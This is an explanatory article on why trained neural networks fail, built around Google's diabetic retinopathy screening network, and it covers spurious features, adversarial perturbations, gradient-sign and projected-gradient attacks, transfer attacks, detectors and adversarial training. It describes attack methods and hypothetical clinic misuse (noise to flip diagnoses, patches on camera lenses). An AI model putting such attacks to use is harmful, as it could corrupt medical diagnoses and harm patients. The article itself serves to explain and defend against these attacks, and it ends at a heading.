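# Why neural networks trained on large datasets fail in ways nobody designed

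## How does a neural network learn to find diabetic eye disease in thousands of scans?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer sets these parameters, rather than a person, in a process called training. It works through examples, such as photographs that doctors have already graded, and changes the parameters little by little until the function's output mostly agrees with the grades. Trained networks now read some kinds of medical images about as well as specialists do.

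The people who train a neural network choose the examples and supply the right answers, but the network develops its method of getting from one to the other during training. That method may not resemble what a person would do, so networks fail in ways that nobody planned. The best-known failures are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. A network can also fail without an attacker, for instance by doing well on every test its makers run and then doing badly in a hospital with different cameras. Researchers have several competing explanations for these failures, and judging them requires a fairly exact idea of what training does.

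Screening for diabetic eye disease is a convenient case because researchers have documented nearly every stage of it, from training to deliberate attacks to use in clinics. The central study came from Google. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to identify patients whose eyes need closer attention. *Overview of global publications on machine learning in diabetic retinopathy* found that this paper had the most citations per year of any machine-learning paper on the disease from 2011 to 2021.

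### The disease and the photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in people with diabetes. According to the National Eye Institute's patient guide *Diabetic Retinopathy*, too much sugar in the blood harms the tiny vessels that supply the retina. They become blocked and leak fluid or blood. The eye then grows new vessels to make up for the blocked ones, but these work badly and bleed easily. The early stages usually cause no symptoms. Treatment can stop vision from getting worse but cannot undo the damage, so doctors want to find the disease before the patient notices symptoms.

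Doctors often look for diabetic eye disease in a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye. In a healthy eye, the photograph shows an orange-red background with blood vessels branching out from a pale disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. To find disease, doctors look for particular kinds of damage, called lesions. Microaneurysms are small bulges in the vessels that look like red dots. Haemorrhages are spots of leaked blood. Hard exudates are yellowish deposits from leaking fluid, and cotton wool spots are fluffy white patches where the blood supply has failed.

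The doctor uses these findings to assign a grade. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) lists the lesions that define each grade on the international scale, which Google's graders used. The last column gives the follow-up that most guidelines recommend, according to Gulshan and colleagues.

| Grade | What the doctor finds | Usual follow-up |
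| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No lesions | Yearly screening |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | Yearly screening |
| Moderate | Also haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots, but no sign of the severe grade | New examination in six months |
| Severe | More than twenty haemorrhages in all four quadrants, or veins swollen like strings of beads in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one | Specialist within weeks to months |
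| Proliferative | Newly grown vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | Specialist within weeks to months |

Diabetes can also cause swelling in the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. A flat photograph does not show swelling, so the graders used hard exudates as a substitute and counted any within one disc diameter of the macula as referable macular oedema. The network had to detect referable diabetic retinopathy, which means a grade of moderate or worse, referable macular oedema, or both.

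A programmer could try to write all of this knowledge down. In much of the earlier work, experts specified what to measure and engineers wrote code to measure it. Such a quantity is called a feature. For neural networks, the term covers any quantity computed from the input that a network can use to predict the answer, whether or not a person could name it. The number of red dots is a feature, and so is the average greenness of the upper left corner. Gulshan and colleagues specified no features and let the network learn them during training.

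### What went into the training

The team collected 128,175 fundus photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network, and from three eye hospitals in India. Fifty-four American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded them between May and December 2015, giving each photograph three to seven independent grades. One grader did 20 photographs and another did 62,508. The team deliberately included extra abnormal images, so 28.1% of the 118,419 photographs with a usable verdict on referable disease were positive, several times the share among ordinary screening patients.

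Before training, software shrank each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels. Every pixel has three colour values, so the network receives a list of 268,203 numbers. The network is a function that turns this list into a few numbers between 0 and 1, one for each yes-or-no question: is the retinopathy moderate or worse, is it severe or worse, is there referable macular oedema, and is the photograph good enough to grade?

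The function has many layers. Early layers combine neighbouring pixels into local features such as edges and spots, and later layers combine those into features of the whole image. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2015) introduced the layout, called Inception-v3, for photographs of everyday objects, and nothing in it is specific to eyes. Gulshan and colleagues' version had 22 million parameters, about 170 for every photograph in the collection.

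### Training, step by step

For one photograph, training goes as follows.

1. The parameters start at random values, and the output has nothing to do with the disease. (That is the textbook version, which Gulshan and colleagues also give. In fact they started from the parameters of a network that could already name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This made training faster and the result better.)
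2. The computer feeds in the photograph and calculates the output. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.1 that the retinopathy is moderate or worse.
3. It compares this with the doctors' grade. Suppose they graded the eye as moderate, so that the right answer is 1.
4. It expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) when the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no, where p is the predicted probability. Here the loss is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. A prediction of 0.9 would have given about 0.1.
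5. It calculates the gradient: for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the parameters to knobs. Trying out 22 million knobs one at a time would take far too long, but a method called back-propagation finds all the rates in one sweep from the output back to the input.
6. It moves every parameter a tiny distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
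7. It goes on to other photographs and does the same again, many times over.

In symbols, with θ for the whole list of parameters, step 6 is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · (gradient of the loss)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. When members of the same team rebuilt the network a year later, they used a learning rate of 0.001 and averaged the gradient over 32 photographs at a time, as Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, report. Training reached its best point within 60,000 such steps, which comes to fewer than twenty passes through the photographs. The software also flipped photographs at random and shifted their brightness, contrast and colour, so that the network could not lean too heavily on an exact shade.

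The team had to decide when to stop training, because a network with this many parameters can start to fit peculiarities of individual training photographs, and its performance on new ones then gets worse. So they trained on 80% of the collection and used the other 20%, the tuning set, to see when performance peaked. They trained ten networks this way and averaged their predictions.

### What the loss contains

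Over the whole training set, the quantity that training reduces is the average loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here N is the number of photographs, xᵢ is the list of pixel values in photograph i, yᵢ is the doctors' diagnosis for it, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's prediction, and ℓ is the loss on a single photograph. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the lecture slides *Empirical risk minimization* give it in the same form for any kind of data.

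The only information about eyes in this formula is in the pairs of xᵢ and yᵢ. It has no term for a microaneurysm, a blood vessel or a retina, and it would be the same for pictures of cats and dogs labelled "cat" and "dog". Two networks that give the same predictions on the training photographs have the same average loss, even if one responds to haemorrhages and the other to something that happens to occur alongside them.

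The gradient makes this more concrete. The last layer of a network like this one is a weighted sum. It takes the features that the earlier layers have computed, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results up, and squeezes the total into a probability p. For the cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the weight wₖ of feature number k comes out very simply:

∂ℓ/∂wₖ = (p − y) · φₖ(x)

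In the example above, p − y is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. If feature k has the value 2 on this photograph, the gradient is −1.8, and with a learning rate of 0.001 the weight goes up by 0.0018. On a healthy eye, p − y is positive, so the weights of the active features go down. Over many photographs, a feature gains weight if it tends to be high on the diseased eyes that the network is still getting wrong, and the rule has no other condition.

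Suppose φ₁ responds to dark red blots and φ₂ to the slight colour cast of one make of camera. If a hospital with that camera happens to see sicker patients, both features go along with the verdict, and the same rule raises both weights. An ophthalmologist would throw the second feature out at once. Nothing in L(θ) does so, unless the training set has enough photographs in which camera and disease come apart. (The earlier layers obey the same principle with a longer formula, so training shapes the features themselves this way too.)

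### How well it worked

A network could in principle reach a low loss on the training photographs by memorising them, so researchers check it on a test set, a collection of examples that played no part in training. Gulshan and colleagues used two test sets, EyePACS-1, with 9,963 photographs from American screening sites, and Messidor-2, with 1,748 photographs from three French hospitals. Eight ophthalmologists graded every photograph in the first set and seven graded every photograph in the second, and the majority grade counted as correct.

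A screening test's sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more disease but also flags more healthy patients.

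The AUC, or "area under the curve", sums up performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, according to Google's teaching page *Classification*. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Gulshan and colleagues reported results at two thresholds. They chose the first to match the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98%, and the second to reach the high sensitivity that screening needs.

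| Test set | AUC | Threshold for high specificity | Threshold for high sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EyePACS-1 | 0.991 | Sensitivity 90.3%, specificity 98.1% | Sensitivity 97.5%, specificity 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | 0.990 | Sensitivity 87.0%, specificity 98.5% | Sensitivity 96.1%, specificity 93.9% |

EyePACS-1 had 8,788 fully gradable photographs (the paper's abstract has 8,878, a misprint), and 683 of them showed referable disease. At the first threshold, the network found 617 of the 683, missed 66, and raised 150 false alarms. At the second, it would have missed only about 17 but raised roughly 535 false alarms. These figures leave out 1,158 photographs that were not fully gradable, which a real clinic would have to deal with.

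This was a big step for 2016. Gulshan and colleagues cite an earlier automated system that reached a similar sensitivity on Messidor-2, 96.8%, but with a specificity of 59.4%, so it wrongly flagged about 40% of healthy eyes. The new network wrongly flagged about 6%. In *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, Peng and Gulshan (2016) also compare the network with eight ophthalmologists on EyePACS-1, using a combined measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.95, and the ophthalmologists' median score was 0.91.

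To find out how many photographs the network needed, Gulshan and colleagues trained new networks on random subsets of 208 to 103,698 photographs and compared their specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 97%. Performance climbed steeply at first and levelled off at around 60,000 photographs, about 17,000 of them with referable disease. (Others have read the same curve as flattening at about 40,000.) More photographs of the same kind then helped very little, but the team thought that more varied photographs, taken at new clinics, might improve performance further.

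### What an AUC of 0.99 leaves open

The score measures agreement with a vote among doctors, who did not always agree with each other. All eight ophthalmologists gave the same verdict on only 19.6% of the EyePACS-1 photographs with referable disease. Krause and colleagues used a stricter standard. Three retina specialists graded a new set of photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Working alone, each specialist had caught only 74% to 82% of the eyes that the group later agreed had moderate or worse disease. The 2016 network, rebuilt and tested on the same set, had an AUC of 0.942. The comparison with the original 0.991 is inexact because the photographs were different and macular oedema did not count, but part of the original figure probably reflects a more lenient reference standard.

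Krause and colleagues also point out that a microaneurysm, the lesion that defines the mild grade, may take up one pixel or less in a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, where a person would struggle to find it. With images of 779 by 779 pixels, where a microaneurysm covers about seven pixels, the same model's AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.960. This improvement fits the idea that the network was using lesions. But it had done well without most of the fine detail, and gains became marginal beyond about 450 by 450 pixels. The network may have relied on the larger lesions of moderate disease, but the experiment can't distinguish these from other patterns that remain in the smaller images.

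In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) rebuilt the method from its published description. They used the same network design and the same ImageNet starting weights, but trained on public EyePACS photographs that had only one grade each. Their network reached an AUC of 0.951 on EyePACS photographs held back for testing, but only 0.853 on Messidor-2.

Voets and colleagues could not determine why. Their single grades were less reliable, their settings may have been worse, and their Messidor-2 grades applied to patients rather than to single photographs. They also report the original team's view that the most significant reason for the gap between the two test sets was that a network trained on a single collection may fit the cameras and patients in it, as in the colour-cast problem from the last layer. In the Google team's earlier experiments, this effect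 had shifted the AUC by up to 10%.

Gulshan and colleagues had seen the risk, and it was one reason why they used photographs from hundreds of clinics with a range of cameras. They thought that the network probably did learn to recognise haemorrhages and microaneurysms, though nobody had told it to. But they did not test this, and they listed the uncertainty as a fundamental limitation of the method. Since the network received only images and grades, it might be using features "previously unknown to or ignored by humans". The exact features, they wrote, were "still unknown". Their two test sets could not have revealed them, because a test set checks whether the answers are right and is silent on how the network reached them. (Later experiments did find information in eye photographs that eye doctors had not known was there, and trials in clinics brought difficulties that the test sets had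 missed.)

### The popular explanation

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues brought the question to a wider public in March 2019 with *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, published in *Science*. They warned that a small, carefully designed change to an input can completely alter a medical system's output and lead to a confident but plainly wrong conclusion. Finlayson's main worry was financial. Doctors and hospitals already game the billing system, as Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) reports, and Finlayson expected some of them to start fooling the software that insurers use to catch fraud. Matthew Lungren, a radiology researcher at Stanford, found such scenarios a bit far-fetched. Their disagreement was over whether people would attempt these attacks, and it did not address why the attacks work.

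Metz and Smith, who covered the paper for *The New York Times*, wrote that neural networks can behave unexpectedly because they learn on such a large scale. Most people who have heard any explanation have probably heard one like this. It sounds reasonable, since nobody can keep track of 22 million parameters or look through 128,175 photographs.

As a claim about causes, though, it is vague, because "scale" could mean several things. If it means the number of examples, N, the formula for the average loss gives some reason to doubt the claim. N appears there only as the number of terms to average, and a larger N makes some accidents rarer. A feature that matches the verdicts by luck in 208 photographs will hardly ever do so in 100,000. But more photographs of the same kind cannot remove a real correlation between the verdicts and some other feature in those clinics, such as the make of the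 camera. "Scale" could also mean the 22 million parameters, or the 268,203 numbers that make up a single photograph, and the formula alone does not rule out either as a cause.

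## How can a change too small to see reverse a diagnosis?

A digital photograph stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Nobody can see the difference if every value goes up or down by one. Yet a change of that size can make a network that screens fundus photographs classify a diseased eye as healthy.

To state this exactly, rescale the values so that black is 0 and white is 1, and write x for the list of values in a photograph that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a second photograph, x + δ, such that

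|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f gives the network's diagnosis, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the most that any single value may change. With ε = 1/255, every value can move by one step. The new values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid picture.

Researchers choose an ε so small that the right answer can't have changed, though the definition doesn't mention human eyesight. Some researchers instead limit the total change or the number of pixels that change. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the two are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

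### From spam filters to photographs

Spammers exploited this kind of weakness long before anyone tried it on photographs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when computer scientists began to show that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam message could get it past a filter while keeping it readable. The filters were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights.

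*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes a general attack that works on any classifier with a smooth enough score. The attack computes how the score changes with each input value, then adjusts the input to lower the score. The paper tests it on software that looks for malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing things tends to break the file. Against a linear classifier, five to ten additions were nearly always enough. Small neural networks seemed much tougher at first, but only because their scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones allowed many of the stalled attacks to progress.

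In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in large image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and found a barely visible one for every picture they tried. In one set of examples, a well-known network classified a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches after they were altered. The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in pixel brightness.

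Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail completely when a much smaller change has the right pattern.

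### Finding the pattern

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead calculates how the loss would change with each pixel value, by continuing back-propagation one step further, to the input.

The simplest case is a linear classifier that works directly on the pixel values, with a weight wᵢ for each value xᵢ. Its gradient looks much like the training rule for the last layer of a deep network:

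∂ℓ/∂xᵢ = (p − y) · wᵢ

For a diseased eye, y is 1 and p − y is negative. The loss therefore rises if the attacker darkens the values with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Since the attacker may move every value by up to ε, it makes sense to use the whole allowance everywhere:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

where "sign" turns each number into +1 or −1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this one-step attack as the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one calculation of the gradient.

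In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the direction that was best at the start may not stay best. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. This method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker uses it to increase the loss.

### Attacking a network without access to it

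These calculations require the network's parameters. Researchers call an attack with this full access a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute network on similar data, create adversarial examples for it, and submit them to the real network. If the examples fool the real network too, the attack has transferred.

An attacker without access to a model usually still knows something about it. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker knows what the system is for, and so has a good idea of what kind of data it was trained on. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained substitute models on only 100 files, labeled with the target's classifications. Attacks developed on these substitutes worked almost as well as attacks with full access to the target.

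Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial digits made for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the second half. Random noise of about the same strength caused 2.4%, hardly more than the network's ordinary error rate. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for equally strong noise. The two networks had no training examples in common, so their shared weakness could not come from quirks of particular training digits.

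### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that wrong answers lie in tiny, improbable pockets, scattered so densely that almost every picture is near one. This fitted the idea that deep networks are extremely convoluted functions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums.

Their argument starts with the score of a linear classifier, Σ wᵢxᵢ. A perturbation changes it by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If the attacker gives each δᵢ the same sign as its weight, every term in the sum is positive and the score rises by

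ε · m · n

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses all the signs. The limit ε on each value stays the same however large the picture is, but the total effect grows with n.

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and an attacker moves every value by 1/255, each change shifts the score by only about 0.000004. When the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all the shifts go in the same direction and add up to about 1.05. When the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total is one shift multiplied by √268,203, or about 0.002. The matched changes therefore move the score about 518 times as far as random ones, though both alter every value by the same amount.

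A shift of 1.05 is enough to matter. If the classifier gives an eye a 70% probability of disease, the aligned push lowers this to 45% and reverses the verdict at a threshold of one half. At 90%, the attacker needs an ε of just over 2/255. To get the same effect from random signs, ε would have to be about 4, or four times the whole range from black to white. (The weights here are only an illustration. A real fundus photograph also has black corners, and an attacker can't darken a black pixel, so the true shift would be slightly smaller.)

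For a linear classifier this is arithmetic, and Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with an ε of 0.25. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If that makes them nearly linear over short distances, one step along the gradient should fool them too. When the researchers tested this, a deep network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

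Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a different kind of network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. This supports their view that linear behaviour makes networks highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. However, this kind of network is much worse at recognising unaltered digits.

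### What the linear explanation leaves out

This explains why random noise is harmless, why simple classifiers are vulnerable as well as deep ones, and why a one-step attack works. It also gives a more exact meaning to the popular idea that "scale" is to blame. The n in the formula is the number of values in one picture. The formula doesn't include the number of training photographs or the number of parameters, except that a linear classifier needs one weight for each value.

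But this arithmetic takes the weights as given. Suppose a linear classifier responded only to the darkness of haemorrhages, and that a haemorrhage is 50 steps darker than the retina around it. An attacker who can move each pixel value by one step could reduce that difference by only a fiftieth. For such a small change to reverse a clear diagnosis, the classifier must be relying mostly on patterns about as faint as the perturbation. The arithmetic doesn't explain why training would favour these patterns when the photographs contain lesions that a doctor can see.

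Goodfellow and colleagues also used this explanation for why a change that fools one network often fools others. They argued that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, but acknowledged that the explanation did not account for all the mistakes that different networks share.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raised a more direct objection. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper introduced a way to find every bend along a straight line between two inputs. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. Instead, they lay on different pieces, with significantly more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the explanation.

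It does rule out the strict version, but a looser one may still be true, because an attacker only needs the function to be straight enough that the gradient at the start remains a useful guide.

How well a linear approximation of a network explains its failures seems to depend on the task. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, ran one-step and many-step attacks on networks for several kinds of medical image, with ε at 1/255. On fundus photographs, a single step cut accuracy from 91.03% to 1.15%, and projected gradient descent, a many-step attack, cut it to 0%. On photographs of skin lesions, a single step left accuracy at about 30%, while the many-step attack brought it below 1%. The linear approximation is therefore nearly sufficient for the fundus network but leaves out something important about the skin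 network.

### Attacks on retinopathy networks

The 2019 article in *Science* that brought medical attacks to public attention followed a more technical study by some of the same people, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). They trained a network to detect referable diabetic retinopathy in photographs from a public competition. Its AUC was 0.910, lower than that of Google's network, though the two were tested on different photographs. They then attacked their network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and an ε of 0.02, which let each pixel value change by at most about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

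For comparison, they also tried visible patches. One kind came from a real photograph that the network had classified very confidently as the opposite diagnosis. Another was a pattern they computed to mislead the network as much as possible on any photograph.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUC | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 0.910 | 90.4% |
| Invisible perturbation, full access | 0% | 0.000 | 100% |
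| Invisible perturbation, no access | 0.01% | 0.002 | 90.9% |
| Patch from a real photograph | 78.5% | 0.828 | 80.8% |
| Computed patch, full access | 0.3% | 0.000 | 99.2% |
| Computed patch, no access | 3.9% | 0.000 | 97.5% |

An AUC of zero is much worse than guessing. It means the attack reversed the ranking, so that every diseased eye scored lower than every healthy one. The invisible noise reduced accuracy to zero, while the patch from a real photograph, which added visible evidence for the wrong diagnosis, lowered it by only 12.5 percentage points.

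The row for invisible perturbations without access may be the most alarming, because outsiders rarely have a company's parameters. But Finlayson and colleagues made these perturbations on a second network with the same design, which made the attack considerably easier. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), a later study that included referable retinopathy, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues point out that earlier medical experiments of this kind had also trained both networks on the same data. When they trained the two networks on different data, the attacks became considerably weaker, and weaker still if the designs also differed. The figure of 0.01% is therefore close to the worst case for a real system.

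Bortsova and colleagues also found that transfer can increase dramatically when both networks start from the same ImageNet parameters, which is standard practice in medical imaging. Google's network and Finlayson's both started this way. But an outsider would struggle to assemble the same photographs and grades that Google used.

None of these attacks targeted Google's own network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*. They attacked an Inception-v3 network, using photographs of 299 by 299 pixels and the code that Voets and colleagues had published with their reproduction, and found the network vulnerable too.

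Finlayson and colleagues describe how someone might do this in a clinic. An insurer could add noise to mildly positive photographs to avoid paying for surgery, or an eye doctor could stick a computed patch on the camera lens so that every patient came out positive. Swapping in another patient's photograph would be easier, but retinas are about as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could check whether the eye belongs to the right person, and an adversarial perturbation would pass that check.

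These scenarios are hypothetical. The experiments all used stored photographs and networks the researchers had trained themselves. But breaches of medical computer systems are common. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers. This is evidence that outsiders can get access to the images, but an attacker would need more than that.

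### Easier to fool, easier to catch?

A perturbation of 1/255 was enough for almost every attack on Ma and colleagues' medical networks to succeed, whereas attacks on networks for everyday photographs often needed more than 8/255. The researchers thought medical networks were unusually fragile, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The figure for everyday photographs came from targeted attacks, which had to produce one particular wrong answer out of many. The medical networks had only two answers, and it is easier to push a picture into the only other category.

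As further evidence, Ma and colleagues plotted how the loss changed around individual pictures and found that it rose far more steeply around medical ones. They put this down partly to the rich textures of biological tissue, but mainly to using very large networks, designed to recognize a thousand kinds of everyday object, for much simpler medical tasks.

Encouragingly, the same study found that these attacks can be detected. Ma and colleagues trained a simple detector on features from the second-to-last layer of each network to tell ordinary pictures from attacked ones. Its AUC was above 98% for every attack and every type of medical image. They explained that the network normally concentrates on a small region around the lesion, and the attack shifts its response to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The shift is less obvious in everyday photographs.

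The attacks in that test were designed to fool the diagnostic network but not the detector, and detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the detectors they examined, on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. They included the detector in the loss that the attack optimises, so that a successful perturbation had to fool both the classifier and the detector. One detector had caught 98.5% of ordinary attacks on digits. When they targeted it directly, every attack succeeded, with perturbations only about 10% larger. Bortsova and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily get around many defences once they know of them. The 98% may therefore not hold on fundus photographs if an attacker targets the detector too.

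*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds a little random noise to each picture and measures how much the network's answer changes. The answer barely changes for an ordinary picture, but for an attacked one it tends to move back towards the correct diagnosis. On photographs of healthy and diseased eyes, the method caught between 81.7% and 97.7% of attacked pictures, depending on the network and the attack. It also raised false alarms on 2% to 6% of ordinary pictures, and these would be the only alarms in a clinic that nobody is attacking. These results, too, are for standard attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

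The method could not work on a purely linear classifier. In the worked example, noise of the strength used (a standard deviation of 0.03) would typically move the score by about 0.016 and leave the attacker's shift of 1.05 in place. If noise brings the right answer back, the network's score must curve sharply near the attacked picture. This fits the 2019 objection better than it fits the original linear explanation.

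### Training against the attack

Instead of trying to catch altered pictures, engineers can change what the network learns. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the photographs as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with the average loss on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could produce. For a training set of N photographs, the goal becomes

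minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ max ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ )

where the maximum is over every perturbation δ that changes no value by more than ε. The label yᵢ stays the same, because a change that small does not cure anyone's eye.

This is a min-max problem, with one optimisation inside another. The inner one is the attack, which looks for the δ that raises the loss most while the parameters stay fixed. The outer one is training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss that the attack has just achieved. In practice, the computer takes a batch of photographs, runs several steps of projected gradient descent on each, and then makes an ordinary training step on the altered versions. The next batch needs fresh perturbations, since the network has changed in the meantime. This is adversarial training, and it costs several times as much computation as the ordinary kind. (Goodfellow and colleagues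 had already used a cheaper version, with the one-step attack and a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures.)

If the inner maximum were exact, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could do much damage on those photographs. Projected gradient descent may not find the maximum, because a perturbation it didn't test might raise the loss further. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attack ended in many different places, but nearly always at about the same loss, so they thought other attacks using gradients were unlikely to do much better.

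Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, though not immune. It also helps researchers study why networks are vulnerable, because they can train the same network with and without it and compare what the network learns. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, however faint, while adversarial training does not reward features that an attacker can reverse within the limit ε.

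## Do networks rely on real patterns that people cannot see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the correct label, in new photographs as well as in the training set. In their account, ordinary networks use these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an adversarial perturbation changes them so that they indicate another class. People don't notice the change because they don't use these patterns.

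If networks rely on real patterns that people cannot see, that would explain why training favours such faint patterns, which the linear explanation does not. It would also mean that engineers can't solve the problem just by removing faults from the network, because relying on these patterns is correct by the only standard that ordinary training applies.

### Useful features and robust features

Write y for the right answer, with +1 for a diseased eye and −1 for a healthy one. A feature f turns a photograph x into a number. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the whole population of photographs. They call a feature useful if, for some ρ greater than zero,

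E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over that population. A feature that tends to be positive for diseased eyes and negative for healthy ones meets this condition, and a feature unrelated to the disease scores 0. Because the average covers the population and not just the training set, a pattern that matches the training labels by luck doesn't count.

A feature is robustly useful if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every photograph. For some γ greater than zero,

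E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over every allowed perturbation δ. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary photographs, but under attack its average falls below zero, so it becomes evidence for the wrong answer. The darkness of a haemorrhage is robust against an attacker who can change each pixel value by one step. A texture that differs by half a step between diseased and healthy eyes is not.

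The ordinary loss makes no distinction between the two. Ilyas and colleagues show this with a classifier that adds up features with weights w and a constant b, and with the simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label:

loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w·f(x)) ] = −b·E[y] − Σ w·E[ y · f(x) ]

Each feature enters the loss only through E[y · f(x)], which is its usefulness. If haemorrhages and the faint texture both have a usefulness of 0.3, swapping one for the other leaves the loss unchanged. Cross-entropy is more complicated, but it also has no term for what would happen to a feature if the pixels changed. Adversarial training adds such a term, which for a single feature with a positive weight w is −w·E[ min y · f(x + δ) ]. If that expectation is negative, increasing w raises the loss.

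For features that are themselves weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a simple formula. If an attacker can change each value by up to ε, then

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (sum of the absolute weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum)

The numerator also appeared in the linear explanation, as the most that an attacker can move a score. Goh calculated a version of this for features that distinguish trucks from frogs in small photographs. Features made of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single feature was both highly useful and fragile. But when Goh added up many of the weak, fragile features, each with the appropriate sign, the sum was highly useful and still fragile.

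### Ten thousand weak clues

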